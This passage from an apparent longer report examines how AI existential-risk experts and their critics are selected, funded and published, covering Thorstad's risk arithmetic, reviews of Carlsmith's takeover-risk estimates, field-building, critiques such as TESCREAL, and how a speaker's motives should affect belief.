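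Thorstad also disputes step 7, which Open Philanthropy didn't ask the reviewers about. People often assume that a higher risk of extinction makes it more valuable to reduce that risk. In a 2023 paper he showed that this can fail. Suppose humanity faces the same risk *r* in every century, and each century that it survives is equally valuable. The expected number of centuries still to come is:

(1 − r) / r

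At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity can expect four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk, but leaving later risk unchanged, would raise that to five. At a risk of 1 percent, it would raise the expectation from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because when the risk we remove now is higher, the risk that remains in later centuries is higher too.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century but only 0.1 percent in each later one. Surviving this century then leads to about a thousand more centuries on average, so removing the 20 percent risk is worth about 200 centuries. Many longtermists believe that the present is unusually dangerous, and some expect aligned AI to make later centuries safer. Thorstad argues that they need this belief to justify the enormous value they place on reducing risk, and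 that they have to defend it separately. His calculation weakens the case based on people alive today much less, because those people have every reason to want this century to be safe.

### Do outsiders object to different steps?

Carlsmith's reviewers only partly fit the pattern we might expect. In that pattern, insiders argue about how hard alignment is and how soon AI will arrive, while outsiders doubt that such machines are feasible, that they could overpower people or that anybody can estimate the risk.

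It fits worst on feasibility. In the first table, Wallace, an outsider, gave step 1 the lowest probability, 10 percent, but Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel gave the next lowest. The superforecasters, the software engineer and the academic computer scientist were more confident of step 1 than Carlsmith was. Some outsiders shared Wallace's doubt, including five of the 21 superforecasters, who initially gave 20 percent or less.

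Insiders disagreed about alignment, with estimates for step 3 ranging from Garfinkel's 15 percent to Soares's 95 percent. But outsiders didn't generally reject this step. The superforecasters thought alignment was more likely to be a serious problem than Carlsmith did, and the engineer put the probability at 80 percent.

The reviews can't show how many outsiders reject the method, because somebody who thinks such probabilities are worthless is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire that asks for them. The strongest critics among the reviewers were Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who thought the method made the risk look too small. Tim Harford and Heidy Khlaaf object to numbers like these for a different reason, which a better way of multiplying them wouldn't address. The software engineer came closest to their view, asking for a simpler argument and less precision.

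The pattern holds best at step 5. All five risk researchers in the first table gave at least a 20 percent chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into permanent disempowerment. The superforecasters gave 13.5 percent at first and 5 percent later, and the academic computer scientist gave far less than 1 percent. Wallace and the engineer are exceptions, at 75 and 90 percent. Thorstad, who knew the arguments as well as most risk researchers, gave 0.5 percent, so knowing the literature doesn't by itself make people pessimistic about recovery.

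## How each community selects, funds and publishes its experts

Readers who can't judge step 5 themselves may want to know what specialists in AI risk think. Most of them believe the argument as a whole, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who already believe the argument are far more likely to become specialists.

Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument that AI threatens human existence, and 10 percent find it convincing. Half of those 100 go on to work on AI risk because they think humanity's survival depends on it. Of the other 900, 1 percent join them, perhaps for the salary or because they like the technical problems. The field then has 59 members, and 50 of them, or about 85 percent, believed the argument before they did any research.

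Selection also changes the mix of opinion outside the field. Of the 941 students who go into other work, 50 (about 5 percent) believe the argument. If these students become economists and doctors, most of their colleagues will find the argument unconvincing, although none of those colleagues has researched it either.

These figures depend on how strongly belief affects the choice of career. In the example, believers are 50 times as likely to join as everyone else. If they were only twice as likely, they would make up about 18 percent of the new field. A survey ten years later that found 85 percent would then be much better evidence for the belief because, unless the sceptics had left, many members must have changed their minds while doing the work. Seismologists are closer to this second case, since people can want to study earthquakes without believing that Tokyo is about to have one.

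Values also affect the choice to enter the field. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on interviews with people in effective altruism and existential risk research. One interviewee, a graduate student in computer science, at first rejected the arguments about AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He was persuaded to enter the field by thinking more about population ethics, and so about how much the welfare of future people matters. His decision is evidence of his view on step 7, but is hardly evidence of his view on steps 1 to 5.

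One computer science professor thought he might spend more time on AI safety "if I were a better person", but he chose not to because he expected to lose his funding and support fewer students. It would be wrong to class him in a survey as an outside expert with no interest in the subject.

### The route into the field

A new field also has to train people, pay them and decide whose work to read. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how AI safety does this by examining online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed explains in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that they started with the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried until his company collapsed in 2022.

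Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Their method is good for describing how such a community works, but it can't show how many AI safety researchers belong to it, because a search that starts from an effective altruist fund will find many effective altruists.

Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on online forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety research on the same forums. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes a meeting of a real campus group, the University of Pennsylvania's revived effective altruism club, with cheap pizza and talk about careers.

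According to Ahmed, the careers website 80,000 Hours lists jobs that it thinks could help prevent an AI catastrophe, including jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed adds that researchers post work on the forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because they think the problem is urgent. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds much of this. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by an employee of Coefficient Giving, lists 80,000 Hours, university groups and the training programmes MATS and BlueDot Impact among the projects the funder has paid for.

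A student on this route might hear that AI is dangerous from a club organiser, a careers adviser, a teacher and a forecaster. If all four had learned the argument from the same few books, their opinions would not be independent. If she later changed her mind, she might lose her job, her next grant and many of her friends.

Much of this is true of other professions. Economists learn from similar textbooks, circulate papers before peer review and hire one another's students. Ahmed also found that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest, and that some enjoyed the company without considering themselves effective altruists. But AI safety researchers have fewer large funders than economists and can't observe the event they most want to prevent, so they have fewer ways to find out that a popular idea is wrong.

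Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the AI safety field avoided academia's problems by building its own institutions, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. One of these may be independent checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations or remaining risks in some depth.

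The sample is tiny, at ten papers, and one person classified them all. Navaie calculates that the results are compatible with a true rate of independent checking as high as 28 percent. Replication is also rare in many other sciences, so a matching sample from the rest of machine learning would be more useful than a larger sample of alignment papers.

### Paying for criticism

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp both worked at institutes that study existential risk when they criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They objected in particular to what they call the techno-utopian approach. In the 2024 version, they write that this approach defines existential risk by the loss of a vast amount of future value, based on ethical views that most people don't hold. They think it is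 undemocratic to claim to speak for humanity on that basis, especially when the approach suits powerful people who are adding to the risk.

When the first version of the paper came out, Cremer wrote on an effective altruist forum that she and her co-author had lost friends and collaborators over it. Senior scholars had told them privately that they could lose their funding if they criticised the movement's central figures. If scholars believe this, they will drop their criticisms before a funder reads them, so the funder doesn't have to punish anybody. This also makes it hard to measure how much criticism the field has lost.

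Open Philanthropy has published and funded some challenges to its own views on AI. It published hostile reviews of Carlsmith's report and paid for the project in which sceptical superforecasters spent eight weeks arguing with its allies. In 2023 it also ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. The contest drew 135 entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*), and six winners shared $225,000 (*Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a summary on an effective altruist site). Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 to write up the 2022 tournament, though it had not specifically funded the tournament itself.

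The winning essays were more sceptical than the funder, but Schukraft wrote afterwards that he wouldn't interpret them as "collectively moving our views a ton". Perhaps the judges were too attached to their opinions, or the essays weren't good enough to change them. The contest was about when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, so a critic who thinks nobody can estimate such things had no obvious way to enter. A prize is also a single payment, so it does little to reassure a young researcher who needs another grant next year.

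Cremer and Kemp's point about values also has a fairly good answer. People don't need unusual ethical views to object to an AI that kills them, and Charles Jones counted only people alive today when he calculated how much to spend on the risk. The criticism is stronger for futures in which people survive but aren't in charge. Whether such a future is a catastrophe depends partly on what people want, and a small group of researchers can't settle that for everyone else.

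### Two attacks on the ideas behind the field

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, make a harsher criticism. They argue that the moral framework behind much of the work to build artificial general intelligence comes from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build such systems, and talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps its members avoid accountability. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they believe explain why companies want to build these systems. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's institute, lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism.

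Some evidence supports part of this family tree. Taillandier and colleagues describe the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as part of transhumanism, a movement that hopes to transform the human condition through technology. A researcher at Bostrom's institute told them that effective altruism was in a sense "the continuation of transhumanism".

But an idea with an ugly history can still be true. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers still use to measure racial bias in algorithms. The transhumanist sociologist James Hughes and a co-author replied to Gebru and Torres in 2023 by comparing their thesis to a conspiracy theory. That seems unfair to the historical part of Gebru and Torres's work, but the acronym does group people who want opposite things, since some want to build superhuman machines as soon as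 possible and Nate Soares wants everyone to stop. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on systems with defined tasks instead of an all-purpose one, which would also satisfy much of Soares's demand, though their reasons are different from his.

In 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, published a milder criticism, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object that longtermists treat superhuman AI as inevitable, present guesses as calculations, and make a particular moral view look neutral by focusing on an outcome that everybody dislikes. They argue that once a calculation includes a practically unlimited number of future people, it will always outweigh a duty to respect somebody's rights today.

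Critics also suggest that the arguments are convenient for AI companies. The companies lose nothing if machines stay under control, and profits no longer matter if machines kill everyone. The companies can do safety research and seem responsible without answering for the harm their products do now.

Müller and Spielkamp argue persuasively that human rights abuses could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any large danger. They think this route to disaster is about as plausible as misaligned AI, but that longtermists give it far less attention, perhaps because it is harder to model. The philosopher William MacAskill's answer, quoted by Taillandier and colleagues, is that longtermism is compatible with any factual view about how to improve the distant future, so a longtermist could just as well spend her money on courts and newspapers. This answer is a better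 defense of the philosophy than of how longtermists have spent their money.

The charge of inevitability is weaker. Müller and Spielkamp cite Eliezer Yudkowsky as a pessimist who treats AI as destiny, but the article they cite calls for shutting AI development down. Someone who demands that must think people can still choose, and it is hard to see how a shutdown would help the companies' profits. Carlsmith gave a 35 percent chance that the relevant technology would not be feasible by 2070.

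Müller and Spielkamp also report that Open Philanthropy's fellowship scheme placed a technology adviser with an American senator who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the funder gained access to an important office, but showing influence would require evidence that the senator acted differently because of the adviser.

### Pressures on outside experts

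Economists and virologists who ignore existential risk also have careers to protect, but nobody seems to have studied them as closely as Ahmed and her colleagues studied people who worry about it.

A young economist who needs publications to keep her job has good reason to study how chatbots affect wages in call centres rather than whether AI could cause human extinction. She can get data on wages, and a journal can find reviewers who know how to judge her methods. A paper about extinction would have no data, and the reviewers might disagree about whether it was economics. Economics journals would therefore publish few papers on extinction even if many economists were privately worried, so the lack of papers does not show that economists are unconcerned.

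Senior researchers can also survive a reputation for wild speculation more easily than junior ones. Geoffrey Hinton, Timothy Gowers and Charles Jones were all eminent before they wrote about the risk. We should therefore expect most outsiders who speak up to be senior, whatever their junior colleagues think. Outsiders who became known for dismissing the risk also have a reason not to speak up, since they would have to retract in public. In a discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on an effective altruist forum, one long-standing sceptic mentions the "ego hit" of admitting a mistake as a possible reason for not changing position.

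Specialists may also resent newcomers who tell them what matters in their own subject. Taillandier and colleagues describe an effective altruist who calculated the value of research on neglected tropical diseases without having worked on them before. The specialists used "neglected" to exclude malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, but he included them. Herbert Lin, who complains that very few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons, may be defending his territory, and he may also be right.

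Critics who work on AI's present harms have the most direct conflict of interest, because they compete with risk researchers for grants and politicians' attention. Ahmed has spoken to civil society advocates who feel that the AI safety community has a monopoly on how people imagine the future. AlgorithmWatch complains that its opponents receive "outsized resources", which may well be true, but AlgorithmWatch would also benefit if donors believed it.

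These critics have their own tests of whose work to take seriously. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, drew on 75 interviews with people in technology, including developers and activists, and found that some work on AI ethics had gained legitimacy by adopting numbers and automated tools, while richer but less measurable kinds of criticism had not. The critics also have their own places to publish, such as a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that included the papers by Ahmed's team and by Gebru and Torres. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* reports that the issue's editors think a small group of rich industrialists limits what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. Editors with that view are presumably more receptive to some conclusions than to others.

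*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses a network of more than 6,000 papers and finds that authors in AI safety and AI ethics connect mostly with others in their own field. It is therefore fair to call AI safety insular, but its critics in AI ethics are open to the same criticism.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out other concerns

Competition for attention matters less if people can worry about two things at once. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether they can in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various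 risks.

Hoes and Gilardi chose at random who saw which headlines about AI. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. People were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which each frightening story about the distant future makes readers care less about the present. Because it comes from a randomized experiment, it is better evidence than the correlations both sides had been using.

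But Ahmed's complaint is mainly about legislators' time and foundations' budgets, which are limited in a way that concern is not. She says that work on AI and biological weapons has taken energy away from more ordinary regulation, and that policymakers have limited time. To test this, a researcher would need something like records of parliamentary hearings rather than an experiment with headlines. The researcher could then check whether sessions on extinction replaced sessions on discrimination or were added to them.

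### Expertise on an event without precedent

If both communities filter their members, a reader might look for a neutral group of experts to decide between them. To define who counts as an expert, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans start with what people can do. Someone with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as running an experiment or designing a reactor. Someone with interactional expertise has learned to discuss the work fluently with the people who do it, but can't do it.

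Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test, he and a physicist answered technical questions about the subject, and nine specialists tried to tell which was which. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist, even though he couldn't have built a detector.

Experience matters more than credentials in this scheme. After the Chernobyl accident, government scientists gave bad advice to sheep farmers in the north of England because they knew about radioactive caesium but not about local soil or how sheep graze. The farmers had this local knowledge but no degrees in the subject.

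Nobody has contributory expertise in human extinction, because nobody has ever caused or prevented it, but some people have such expertise in parts of the argument. Alignment researchers train models and look for faults in them, which is relevant to step 3, and officers who have run military operations know something about step 5. Interactional expertise across several of these fields seems scarcest. A virologist who could talk fluently with alignment researchers would be unusually useful, as would an alignment researcher who had spent five years around virologists, but neither has much professional reason to acquire the skill.

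Risk researchers sometimes conclude that they are the experts by default. Taillandier and colleagues trace the reasoning of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly because few of the people who "ought to know better" endorsed its work. A few years later he had concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom or the institute's staff. Between 2016 and 2023, Open Philanthropy gave more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research.

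Karnofsky was probably right that no field covered the question. But thinking about a question for a long time doesn't guarantee knowledge, as the history of astrology suggests. Because of his decision, many of today's specialists owe their careers to a funder that already took the danger seriously, so their agreement can't independently confirm that the funder was right.

Effective altruists' earlier work on poverty was easier to check than their work on the long-term future. In 2012 Giving What We Can, an organisation founded by philosophers, revised its estimate of how much good deworming pills do after errors came to light in the figures it had used. Its members were amateurs in tropical medicine, but other people were treating patients and running trials, so a mistake had a chance of being noticed. Some effective altruists know they have much less evidence about the long-term future.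 One told Taillandier and colleagues that estimates of very large expected value were "kind of like magic numbers", and another hoped that longtermism was not just the fad of a strange cult.

### What a motive can show

The writer C. S. Lewis imagined a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, we would have to do the sum ourselves, because studying his psychology wouldn't tell us. If the sum came out wrong, his wishes might explain the mistake.

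Both sides in the dispute about AI often explain their opponents' motives instead of checking their arguments. A critic says that risk researchers believe in the danger because it pays their salaries and makes them feel important, and a risk researcher says that AI scientists deny it because regulation would cost them money. Both may be describing real motives, but neither has shown that any of the seven steps in the argument is true or false.

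Nobody can fully calculate the risk from AI, so people have to rely partly on what others tell them, and the motives of those others affect how much their claims should count. Suppose you think a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and you hear a warning from a campaigner who would give it 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the warning should raise your estimate only to about 11 percent. If it came from someone who would give it 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't, it should raise your estimate to 40 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a company lobbyist who says that everything is fine.

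The campaigner's warning provides almost no evidence for the danger and none against it, so it should barely change an estimate of the risk. People who learn that a speaker has a financial interest often mistakenly conclude that the opposite of what he says must be true.

A sacrifice can make a speaker more credible, but mainly by showing that he is sincere. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before he could keep any of his shares, so he probably didn't warn about extinction for the money. He could still have been selected into a company full of people who shared his fears and learned most of what he believed from them.

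Experts' motives matter a great deal when they give a p(doom) without supporting evidence or argument, because the listener has little except their judgement to go on. Motives matter much less for the trial of novices in a laboratory, because its organisers published their methods and how many people succeeded, and someone who distrusts them can repeat it.
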